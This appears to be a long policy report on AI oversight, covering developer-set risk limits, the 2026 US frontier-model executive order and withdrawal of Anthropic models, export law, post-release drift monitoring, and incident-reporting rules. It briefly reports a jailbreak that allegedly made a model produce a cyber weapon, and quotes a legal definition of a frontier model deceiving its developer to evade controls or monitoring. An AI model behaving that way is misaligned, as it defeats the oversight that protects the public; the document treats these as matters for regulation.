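### Should developers set their own limits?

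Critics object that a developer can choose a limit its next model will not reach. Competition makes this worse, because a company with strict limits may have to delay a product while a rival with looser ones sells its own. Developers' record was poor before most of these duties applied. CSIS cites a 2025 index in which only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for abilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. The organisation SaferAI rated the maturity of companies' risk management, and the best company scored 34 per cent.

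Defenders reply that legislators have no agreed limits to write into law. The Code itself describes finding the best safety methods as "an evolving challenge". Governments have made more progress on how to test models than on setting limits. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) gives guidance on choosing automated evaluations, drawing out a model's abilities and finding errors in the test. Two laboratories that follow this advice and get the same score could still disagree about whether the model is safe to release.

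A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a law required the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack made possible by a model to stay below 1 in 1,000. A regulator might estimate it like this:

yearly risk ≈ serious attempts per year × chance of getting past the safeguards × chance that the model's help makes the attack succeed

With 100 attempts, a 1 per cent chance of passing the safeguards and a 0.1 per cent chance of success, the result is 100 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.001, exactly at the limit. Testing the model mainly helps to estimate the chance of success, while the number of attempts depends on how many criminals try. If two experts disagree by a factor of ten on each of the three numbers, always in the same direction, their final estimates differ by a factor of a thousand.

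The defenders are right that a fixed national pass mark for these dangers would be largely arbitrary today. China can set one for prohibited content because assessors can read a model's answers and count those that break the rules, but they cannot count attacks that a model has not yet caused.

But this is a weak argument for leaving the limits entirely to developers, because a regulator can recognise a very lax limit without knowing the ideal one. A regulator could also require companies to express risk estimates as numbers. The Code currently accepts labels such as "moderate", which make companies hard to compare. And it could stop companies from loosening a limit after seeing the test results, which California allows if they publish a justification.

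The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a bill introduced in May, would require the state's new AI office to set minimum standards for developers' frameworks by 1 July 2028. The office would have to consult developers, researchers and civil society first, and review the standards every year. Developers could still choose stricter limits. The office would have to decide what counts as an "unreasonable" level of catastrophic risk, and it would need staff who understand the evaluations well enough to dispute a developer's conclusions.

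## Government testing and permission before release

The laws described so far leave most safety testing to developers or to evaluators they choose. Since June 2026, US agencies have been more directly involved in deciding when the most capable models reach users. They have relied on a voluntary scheme, on informal requests, and on export rules that the government had never before used to control access to an AI model.

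### What the June order created

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, gave agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmark for AI models' advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, consults other officials and decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Reaching this threshold only brings a model within the scheme, and the order sets no score at which a developer must hold a model back.

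Agencies had to design the voluntary framework in the same 60 days. Under it, a developer can ask whether an unfinished model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who get the model early. Early access is partly meant to let operators of critical infrastructure strengthen their defences.

Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) points out that the 30 days run before the release to trusted partners, not before the public release. If a developer finishes a model on 1 September and the government uses the full period, the partners get the model on 1 October. If they then have it to themselves for two weeks, the public gets it on 15 October, more than six weeks after it was ready. The order does not limit how long the partners' stage can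 last.

Because the benchmark is classified, developers may not know in advance whether their models are covered, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. The public also cannot comment on the criteria, as it usually can when an agency sets a standard. But secrecy makes it harder for developers to train a model to pass the test. They can do this with China's test, which is a serious weakness.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, identifies three possible gaps: major developers may decline to take part, the criteria may cover too few models, and the review may be too short to find the risks. The order also provides no new money for the work.

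### From 90 days to 30

A May draft of the executive order would have given the government up to 90 days for review, while some industry officials wanted only 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Industry leaders had argued that a 90-day review would slow American companies relative to Chinese ones, according to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. Trump called off the signing at the last minute. "I didn’t like certain aspects of it," he told reporters, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026).

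The industry had a reasonable case for shorter reviews because developers replace their models quickly. A company that finishes a model every six weeks would have two or three under review at any time if each review took 90 days. A 30-day review would end before the next model was ready.

Under the shorter period, a government team that received a model late or had trouble setting up its tests could easily run out of time. By comparison, the EU's Code of Practice generally requires at least 20 business days for model evaluations, or about 28 calendar days.

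### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to its two newest models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The department gave the company ninety minutes to comply, according to the *Complaint* (2026) filed by Protect Democracy, a non-profit organisation suing for the government's records.

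Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models for everyone. The R Street Institute explains that people typically sign up for such services without giving their nationality and can easily disguise their location. An American user could also pass the answers on to someone abroad.

The two sides disagree about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a way past Fable's safeguards (a jailbreak) that could make the model produce a working cyber weapon. He said that the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic said that the jailbreak was narrow and revealed only a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find.

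The government published neither its letter nor its evidence, so outsiders can't determine how serious the jailbreak was. The R Street Institute reports that the same technique worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the government took no action against. That is a good reason to doubt that officials were applying a consistent safety standard. The government was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over military uses of its models. This conflict makes retaliation a plausible motive but does not prove it.

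On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected American companies and agencies. It lifted the controls on both models four days later, and Fable 5 was back on public sale by 1 July, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The ban had also affected allies. Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it within days.

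### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it instead released the model first to a small group of partners, whose names it shared with officials. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company was working with the government to make the model generally available as fast as it could. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

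No public order required OpenAI to wait those twelve days. But OpenAI had just seen the government force its main competitor to withdraw two models, so it had good reason to expect that refusing might harm the company.

### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline. An official confirmed this two days later and said the White House would discuss the framework with industry the next day, but gave no details of its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House also declined to say who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

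More than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish its AI framework, according to Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. Protect Democracy had requested the text in August under the Freedom of Information Act, the law that gives the public a right to federal records, and sued on 1 September.

On 30 October, the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the list that officials gave to Protect Democracy:

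| Records | Pages | Date |
|---|---|---|
| The framework itself | 7 | 31 July 2026 |
| A draft executive order that discusses legal authority | 7 | 24 May 2026 |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners the government had cleared | 46 | 25 June to 17 September 2026 |

The government's reasons include national security, confidential business information and legal privilege. The national security exemption covers only properly classified information. But according to Protect Democracy, a White House official in August defended keeping the framework private even though it was unclassified. The government may have classified the text later, or the official may have been wrong. A court will probably want an explanation for the discrepancy before it accepts that exemption.

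The government has a better case for withholding the 28 messages, because it says the partners' names come from customer lists that companies submitted in confidence. It could still publish the procedure for choosing partners without naming them, so that companies that want early access would at least know what officials look for.

### Does export law reach a hosted model?

Anthropic runs its models on its own servers. Customers send questions and receive answers, but the model's weights never leave the company. Lawyers disagree about whether a foreign customer who uses such a service is receiving an export.

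The government has not stated the legal basis for its directive. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks it most likely used the Export Administration Regulations, which cover technology as well as physical goods. Under these rules, the Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires it to obtain an export licence, without public consultation. The department has often sent such letters about chip exports to China. Those letters concerned specific customers, whereas the directive covered every foreign national in the world, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

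How far the rules reach depends on what the government says is being exported:

- **The weights:** These fit the rules best, since they are the technology itself. But a control on weights would reach only people who can obtain them, such as foreign employees, and not ordinary customers.
- **The answers:** The rules cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which can include tools for cyberattacks. An answer that explained how to build such a tool might therefore count as an export.
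- **Access to the model:** Export controls have not traditionally covered foreign use of software that stays on American servers. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend the rules to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the existing law fell short.

The government's best argument combines the second and third points. If Anthropic's safeguards cannot reliably block dangerous answers, a ban on all foreign access might be the only way to stop the export of those answers. An essay on a Harvard Law Review blog objects that answers the model has not yet written do not exist. It adds that the department's own export bureau has said that potential access is not a "release" of technology.

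The objection is strong, because the government's argument would let it ban access to almost any capable model by pointing to something the model might write. According to the same essay, Commerce probably could not have relied on its list of controlled items either. A Biden-era rule would have added model weights to that list, but the Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025. The controls ended after 18 days, and their legality remains unsettled.

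### Is this a licensing system?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. Officials set a secret standard, decide who gets early access and have approved the timing of a public release, and any company that objects knows what happened to Anthropic. The right-leaning R Street Institute calls the June directive the preclearance system that the executive order had ruled out, with even less process than the voluntary scheme.

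Defenders can point out that the order rules out compulsory licensing. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, interprets this clause as a firm rejection of an "FDA for AI". Such a body would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. The paper, first published before the directive, adds that the government benchmark could still support such a system later. Defenders can also argue that OpenAI agreed to the delay, that the controls on Anthropic were brief, and that any government may need to act quickly against a dangerous model. The Center for American Progress accepts this last point and says the action against Mythos may even have been legitimate.

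Comparing these events with an ordinary licence helps to separate the two claims.

| Usual feature of a licence | The executive order | What happened in June and July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Selling without permission is illegal | No | Yes for foreign access to two Anthropic models, no for GPT-5.6 |
| Applicants can read the criteria | No, the benchmark is classified | The government published none |
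| The decision has a deadline | Access lasts up to 30 days | No public deadline |
| An applicant can challenge a refusal | The order creates no rights enforceable in court | The government published no appeal procedure |

The order did not create a licensing system in law, because a developer can release a covered model without asking anyone. But Anthropic and OpenAI both needed the government's agreement before they could offer their newest models as they wished, so the critics are right that the arrangement amounted to licensing during those weeks. They are also right that it lacks the protections a real licence would give a company, such as published criteria and a way to appeal.

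The evidence since August is weaker. The 28 messages show that officials were still clearing trusted partners in September, but the voluntary scheme includes choosing partners together. The messages do not show that the government has blocked or delayed another public release. The framework might clarify this, which is a strong reason to publish it.

Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical example of a government that names its own party's national committee a trusted partner before an election but excludes the opposing party's. Nothing suggests this has happened, but outsiders would have no list of partners to check.

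A Just Security article published before the directive predicted that courts would immediately frustrate any permit scheme without a plausible statutory basis. This may be true of a formal scheme, but a company with ninety minutes to comply has almost no time to go to court. It may also prefer to negotiate, since a lawsuit could keep its product off the market for much longer than 18 days.

### What CAISI and AISI test by agreement

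Two government bodies already test models without claiming the power to block them. CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department, has tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's models before release since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. The agreements with those two companies gave the government access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements did not require anyone to publish the results.

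These tests give a developer a second opinion from people who have no product to sell and sometimes have access to secret intelligence about real attackers. The developer can then repair its safeguards, limit access or release the model anyway. A good result does not guarantee that the model is safe, because the testers may have had too little time and the company may change the model after they finish.

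The James Madison Institute argues that CAISI makes new powers unnecessary. It says that if developers shared any model with significant new capabilities a few weeks before release, officials could identify threats and respond through existing channels. The institute also fears that if the government had any power to block releases, a future administration would use it for political ends. The proposal works well while every leading developer cooperates, but it includes no way to deal with one that refuses. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, can demand access to a model and test it.

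The public may also be learning less from CAISI. In June, *CAISI Letter* (2026), from Senator Budd's office, cited reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. If these reports are correct, buyers and other researchers lose one of the few sources of test results that do not come from the developers. The executive order also gave the NSA the decisive role in designating models and left CAISI's parent agency as one of several bodies to consult.

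Britain's AISI also depends on developers' cooperation, so it cannot insist on seeing a model by a particular date. The United States has reportedly asked to test new models before Britain does. The request would fit the order, under which the US government sees a covered model before any other trusted partner. Conner (2026) says in *The Many Open Questions* that it remains unclear whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

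A short American head start would do little harm if Britain's AISI still had several weeks for its own tests before release. If the head start used up that time, AISI would have to test a model that was already on sale. Chatham House warns more generally that restricting foreign safety institutes weakens the shared evidence governments need in an international crisis. Two institutes testing the same model can also catch each other's mistakes.

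### India's short-lived permission rule

On 1 March 2024, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued a short-lived advisory telling online platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-testing" or unreliable AI models to users in India. Platforms also had to label such models as possibly unreliable.

The advisory did not explain how to test a model, what result would be good enough or how long officials would take to decide. Start-ups and investors protested, and a minister said the rule was aimed at large platforms. On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with one that still required labels but no longer required permission.

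India's two-week permission requirement is now mainly of historical interest, but the same problem has returned in the United States. When a government requires permission before deciding how it will judge a model, companies don't know what standard they have to meet. India at least published its requirement, so companies could object to the wording and get it changed.

### Bills in Congress

Congress could replace these improvised arrangements with a statute. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require evaluations of certain models before deployment, according to the Congressional Research Service. A discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 would set rules for transparency, assessment and security testing of frontier models. The Center for American Progress calls two newer bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, early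 attempts to address some of the gaps it sees in federal oversight.

People with different views of the June directive agree on much of what a statute should contain. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block a model if an outside assessment found unacceptable risks, with safeguards against political favouritism. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set meaningful standards and a defined process. The Center for American Progress would allow temporary restrictions if the government disclosed them and the company could challenge them in court.

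These proposals would be a clear improvement on a private letter with a ninety-minute deadline. The hardest part would be setting the standard, because legislators would need to say how much danger justifies a ban. They could start with a narrower rule requiring an independent test and written reasons before any restriction lasts longer than a few days.

A statute would also have to survive a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. It is unclear whether model weights count as speech, but Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system for them should include First Amendment protections either way. The question matters most for open-weight developers, because a rule requiring permission to release models would mean they need permission to publish their weights.

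## Monitoring performance after release

A test before release shows how a system handled one set of data at one time. The system's accuracy can fall later even if its software doesn't change. If the supermarket chain from the earlier example starts using its CV-screening tool for warehouse jobs, or applicants begin writing their CVs with chatbots, the tool will receive CVs unlike those in its test. Its error rates may then rise.

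An AI system's performance can change after release, which engineers call drift. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) lists changes in patients, clinical practice, data and hospital infrastructure among the causes. How staff use a device can also affect its performance. The FDA adds that developers test many AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how a device will behave as conditions change.

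Updates can also change performance, sometimes in other systems that use the updated system's output. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, describes a hospital with several linked AI systems. One estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. If the first system's maker recalibrates it on newer patients, its estimates may improve, but the ward system will then get inputs unlike those in its tests and may miss patients who are getting worse.

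### The monitoring plan, the logs and the deployer

The European Commission's *Article 72* requires the provider of a high-risk system to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The provider uses the data to check that the system still meets the requirements of the EU AI Act, such as those on accuracy and risk management. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. According to Osborne Clarke, the Act defines the purpose of monitoring as finding any need for immediate corrective or preventive action.

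The provider describes its method in a monitoring plan, which is part of the technical documentation. Under a good plan for the CV-screening tool, recruiters might review a sample of rejected applications every three months and compare the results with the firm's original limits, and a named manager could withdraw the tool. A plan might be poor if the provider committed only to reading customer complaints once a year. The Act requires monitoring to be proportionate to the technology and its risks, so an authority could object to the poor plan, but there is no official minimum for it to cite.

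The European Commission's *Article 12*, part of the EU AI Act, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. These logs must help people spot dangerous situations and substantial modifications, and help providers and deployers monitor the system. The article lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. *Record-keeping*, an engineering guide, points out that the Act does not specify what data other high-risk systems must record.

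Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the supermarket chain must monitor the tool according to the instructions, tell the provider about relevant problems and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the tool may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must inform the provider and the authority without undue delay and stop using the tool. Separate rules cover the reporting of serious incidents.

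Logs will not reveal every problem. The tool's log can record that an applicant scored 40 out of 100, but if the chain rejects that person, it never finds out whether they would have been a good employee. If the chain keeps logs for only six months and reviews new staff after a year, it may already have deleted the scores it wants to compare with their performance. Article 26 doesn't expressly require the chain to send its logs to the provider routinely, so the provider would be wise to include that requirement in the sales contract.

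### What the 2026 amendment relaxed

The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans. The July 2026 amendment replaced this requirement with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. The European Parliament and Council argued that this lets providers tailor monitoring to their organisation. Tailoring is reasonable because a hiring tool and a heart monitor need different data. But a binding template would have made plans easier for inspectors to compare, and the guidance may arrive only three months before the high-risk duties begin.

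The amendment postponed the sections that classify systems as high-risk and set their requirements, but it did not postpone Article 72, which is in another chapter. The article has therefore formally applied since 2 August 2026, though it will have little effect until the postponed sections start to apply.

The exemption for systems already on the market is a bigger weakness, because it also covers the monitoring required by Article 72. Exempting these systems from the paperwork required before sale makes some sense, since it would be expensive to redo, but exempting them from monitoring makes less sense because a tool's performance can drift even if the tool hasn't changed.

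The amendment moved the detailed duties for AI in machinery out of the AI Act. The Commission must add equivalent requirements, including monitoring, to the EU's machinery law by 2 August 2028.

### When a change needs a new assessment

A substantial modification, an unplanned change that affects compliance or the system's purpose, requires a new conformity assessment. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance. This requirement applies even if the current deployer keeps the modified system for its own use, according to myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, a copy of the provision. Whoever makes the change becomes the provider, so a customer that alters a tool it bought can take on the provider's legal duties.

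CERRE gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. Its HR department then uses the tool to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. CERRE thinks this is likely to be a substantial modification if the original assessment did not anticipate it. Smaller changes are harder to classify:

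| Change | Reason it might be routine | Reason it might be substantial |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer uses the tool for all its vacancies | Same functions and kind of data | Affects a broader group of people |
| The retailer retrains it on the last 12 months of applications | Ordinary maintenance | Error rates may shift between groups |
| The retailer lowers the shortlist cut-off | Uses a setting the vendor provides | Different people get through |
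| The vendor swaps the general-purpose model inside the tool | The tool's purpose stays the same | Accuracy may change considerably |

Whether a change after release requires another assessment depends heavily on what the provider planned for in its first one. CERRE points out that this gives providers a strategic choice. A firm that tests its tool for shop, warehouse and office jobs at the start pays more for testing but can add those uses later without another assessment. A vague statement that "the model may change" should not count as planning.

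A new assessment doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects that the change didn't affect, according to the EU's *Blue Guide* on product rules, which CERRE cites. CERRE also suggests that regulators publish lists of changes that do and do not require a new assessment, as they already do for medical-device software. Such lists would be most useful for model swaps, because the firm that sells the hiring tool may not control when its supplier retires the old model.

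The hospital example is harder to solve this way. The maker of the risk-scoring system may have planned its update perfectly, and nobody changed the ward system. No single product has undergone a substantial modification, yet the combination has become more dangerous. Article 72's requirement to analyse interactions helps, but each maker needs information from the makers of the other systems to meet it.

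### Medical devices with numerical targets

Medical devices are a useful comparison because their makers can often state performance in two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom the device correctly flags, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears. In the United States, a manufacturer can set a minimum for each before a clinical trial, then submit the results to the FDA when applying for permission to sell the device.

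The best-known early case is IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and gives a result without a specialist. Michael Abràmoff and colleagues tested it on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites and published the results in 2018. Its sensitivity was 87.2 per cent, against a preset target of 85 per cent, and its specificity was 90.7 per cent, against a preset target of 82.5 per cent. The FDA authorised it in April 2018. The 95 per cent confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8 to 91.2 per cent, so the true figure could have been below the target.

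Targets like these apply to one device and one disease, unlike China's national pass mark of 90 per cent, but they give everyone a published figure to compare with later performance. The AI Act also requires providers of hiring tools to declare the tools' accuracy, but the providers choose the metric.

### Approving updates in advance

FDA review of every update would be slow for software that improves often. The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), explains how a manufacturer can get approval for future changes when it first applies. The plan describes the changes, their likely impact, and the methods for developing, testing and introducing them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one.

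Suppose a company expects clinics to buy a new type of retinal camera. In its plan, the company could commit to retraining the software on 5,000 images from that camera and testing it on 1,000 patients whose images were not used in training. It would release the update only if sensitivity stayed above 87 per cent and specificity above 88 per cent (these figures are invented). Training the software to detect glaucoma, a different disease, would fall outside the plan and might need a new submission.

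The EU's exemption for planned changes is similar, but the American version has a stronger check because the FDA reviews the plan before the device goes on sale. Under the EU rules, the provider of a self-assessed system such as the CV-screening tool both writes and approves the plan.

A change control plan mainly governs deliberate updates. Sensitivity can fall without an update, for example if clinics start screening older patients, so someone has to monitor the results to notice.

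### How closely anyone watches cleared devices

The FDA is still working out how to monitor AI devices in ordinary use. In its 2025 request, it asked companies and hospitals which measures they track, what prompts a closer look and how they respond when performance drops. It stated that the request does not propose any policy. In August 2026, the FDA also asked about monitoring after release in a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

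On 3 December, ECRI (2026), a healthcare safety non-profit, announced a contract with the FDA to monitor how AI devices perform in practice. Its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, had said in November that ECRI was looking for hospitals to help build a method for measuring how devices perform over time. He gave no timetable, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). ECRI's existing network for reporting device problems now also accepts reports about AI.

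Schabacker doubts that human review offers much protection by itself. A hospital can require a doctor to look at every X-ray that an AI system has read, but the doctor may only glance at it. The hospital has to audit separately how often doctors catch the system's mistakes. It also has to decide who can switch the system off.

Lee and colleagues reported in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025 that 60 of 950 authorised AI devices had been involved in 182 recalls, and that more than 40 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The share of devices recalled, about 6 per cent, is modest, but it may exclude devices that slowly become less accurate, because a recall requires somebody to notice a fault.

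There is also little evidence from trials. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) searched for studies of every AI device that the FDA had cleared by 5 December 2025. Only 34 were linked to registered prospective trials, which recruit patients and then follow them. Three had been evaluated for outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death or readmission to hospital. Manufacturers may hold unpublished monitoring data that such a search would miss, but doctors and patients cannot use it.

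### Setting a drift alarm

A hospital group could monitor a device with a simple statistical alarm. Suppose its eye-screening device had a sensitivity of 90 per cent at the start. Each month, specialists confirm 200 cases of disease among the people screened, and the group counts how many of them the device flagged. That share will vary by chance even if the device has not changed. The typical size of the variation is the standard error:

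standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n) = √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200) ≈ 2.1 percentage points

Here p is the baseline sensitivity and n is the number of confirmed cases. The group sets its alarm two standard errors below the baseline, at about 85.8 per cent, so the alarm goes off if the device flags 171 or fewer of the 200 cases.

| True sensitivity | Chance of an alarm in one month | Chance of at least one alarm in three months |
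|---|---|---|
| 90% (no change) | 3% | 8% |
| 88% | 16% | 41% |
| 86% | 45% | 83% |
| 84% | 75% | 98% |

A fall to 84 per cent therefore triggers the alarm in about three months out of four and is very unlikely to go undetected for a whole quarter. A fall to 88 per cent is much harder to detect. The group could raise the alarm line to detect small falls sooner, but it already gets a false alarm about once every three years, and a higher line would produce more.

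### Late and missing outcomes

The calculation assumes that the group knows the true diagnosis of all 200 people by the end of the month. If confirmation takes six months, the first alarm comes at least six months late. At 84 per cent sensitivity the device misses 32 cases a month instead of 20, so an extra 72 patients would wrongly get the all-clear during the delay.

With fewer confirmed outcomes, the alarm also misses more real declines. If specialists confirm only 50 randomly chosen cases a month, the standard error doubles and the alarm line drops to about 81.5 per cent. The alarm then has only a 27 per cent chance of detecting a fall to 84 per cent in any one month.

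Outcomes are often missing for a reason, which is worse. Patients whom the device flags go to a specialist, who confirms or rejects the diagnosis. Patients whom it clears usually go home. Suppose that true sensitivity has fallen to 84 per cent, so the device catches 168 cases and misses 32, but only half of the missed cases ever come to light. The group then calculates

measured sensitivity = 168 / (168 + 16) ≈ 91%

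The device appears to be slightly better than its 90 per cent baseline, and the alarm stays silent.

The best remedy is to send a random sample of cleared patients to a specialist anyway, but this is expensive. Suppose the group screens 2,000 people a month, of whom 200 have the disease, and the device's sensitivity and specificity are both 90 per cent. The device clears about 1,640 people, including 20 it should have flagged. Checking one in ten of them means 164 extra appointments to find about two missed cases. If sensitivity fell to 84 per cent, the same sample would find about three missed cases, and that difference is too small to notice in one month.

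A cheaper method is to watch the system's inputs, such as patients' ages and the share of blurred photographs, and its outputs, such as the share of people flagged. These figures are available the same day. A sudden change is a good reason to investigate, but it does not prove that accuracy has fallen, and accuracy can fall without a sudden change in these figures.

The CV-screening firm has the same problem as the hospital group, since employers rarely learn anything about the people they reject. The firm could ask customers to send a small random sample of rejected applications to a recruiter who cannot see the tool's score. Each review would cost far less than a specialist appointment, so a monitoring plan that omits this check would need a good explanation.

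### Why a chatbot is harder to monitor

This kind of alarm needs a count of right and wrong answers. A patient either has diabetic eye disease or does not, even if specialists sometimes disagree, so a diagnosis can be marked right or wrong. The answers of a general-purpose chatbot are often harder to mark. It might write a letter of condolence, repair a computer program and explain a tax rule. Many different letters would be good, and two reviewers might reasonably prefer different ones.

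Changes in what people ask can also look like drift. Suppose a chatbot gives a satisfactory answer to 90 per cent of easy questions and 60 per cent of hard ones. If 80 per cent of questions are easy, its overall score is 84 per cent. If users come to trust it and half the questions they ask are now hard, the score falls to 75 per cent, even though the chatbot does as well on each type of question as before.

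Comparing two versions of a model at the same time can avoid this problem. According to CERRE, providers randomly send some users' questions to an updated model and compare the feedback with that for the current one, so both versions receive the same mix of questions. But the comparison measures what users like, and users may prefer a confident wrong answer to a cautious correct one. The AI Act's research exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and CERRE adds that it is unclear whether these trials count as such testing.

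For narrow tasks, a provider can also monitor results it can check, such as whether a program runs correctly or the chatbot refuses a dangerous request. China's rules on regular evaluation after launch rely on this approach. However, the refusal rate does not measure the quality of the chatbot's tax advice.

CERRE explains that a general-purpose system usually has no initial conformity assessment, so there is no baseline for judging later changes. The AI Act mostly avoids this problem because Article 72 covers only high-risk systems. A company that builds a recruiting tool on a chatbot must establish a baseline for that use. The requirements are less clear when HR staff ask an ordinary AI office assistant to compare candidates. If that use does not make the assistant high-risk, Article 72 does not require anyone to monitor how well it compares them.

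Some generative AI products are medical devices, so the FDA cannot easily avoid the problem of monitoring them after release. Its discussion paper sorts these devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). These categories could help the agency decide which devices need the closest monitoring. A manufacturer would still have to define what counts as a serious error, such as telling someone with chest pain to wait until morning, and pay clinicians to look for such errors in a random sample of conversations.

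## Reporting serious incidents

Reporting laws determine when a company must tell the government that something has gone wrong. In the EU, a report can be about an injury to one person, while the laws in California and New York cover a much narrower set of events.

### What counts as an incident

In EU law, a serious incident is a malfunction or other incident involving an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" certain harms. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the full list:

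- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority in the country where they happened. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk report to the AI Office under Article 55, and the Code of Practice sets their deadlines. The Code also adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights, to the incidents covered by the Act's definition.

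California and New York share a definition of a "critical safety incident", according to the statutes as reproduced by AGORA and the New York State Senate. Any one of four events qualifies:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
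- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". This does not count during an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

Only the last event can qualify before anyone has suffered harm.

| Latest deadline | Law or code | What the company must report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | California and New York | A critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A suitable authority, such as the police |
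| 2 days | AI Act, Article 73 | Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a "widespread infringement" affecting several countries | National authority |
| 2 days | EU Code | Disruption of critical infrastructure | AI Office |
| 72 hours | New York | Any critical safety incident | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| 5 days | EU Code | A serious cybersecurity breach | AI Office |
| 10 days | AI Act, Article 73, and EU Code | A death | National authority or AI Office |
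| 15 days | AI Act, Article 73, and EU Code | Other serious incidents | National authority or AI Office |
| 15 days | California | Any critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services |

*Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, lists the Code's deadlines. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Like the monitoring duty in Article 72, Article 73 already applies formally but will have little effect before December 2027.

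### When the clock starts

Under Article 73, a provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused it, or that this is reasonably likely. If someone has died, the provider must report as soon as it suspects a causal link. The deadlines in the table are outer limits, counted from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident.

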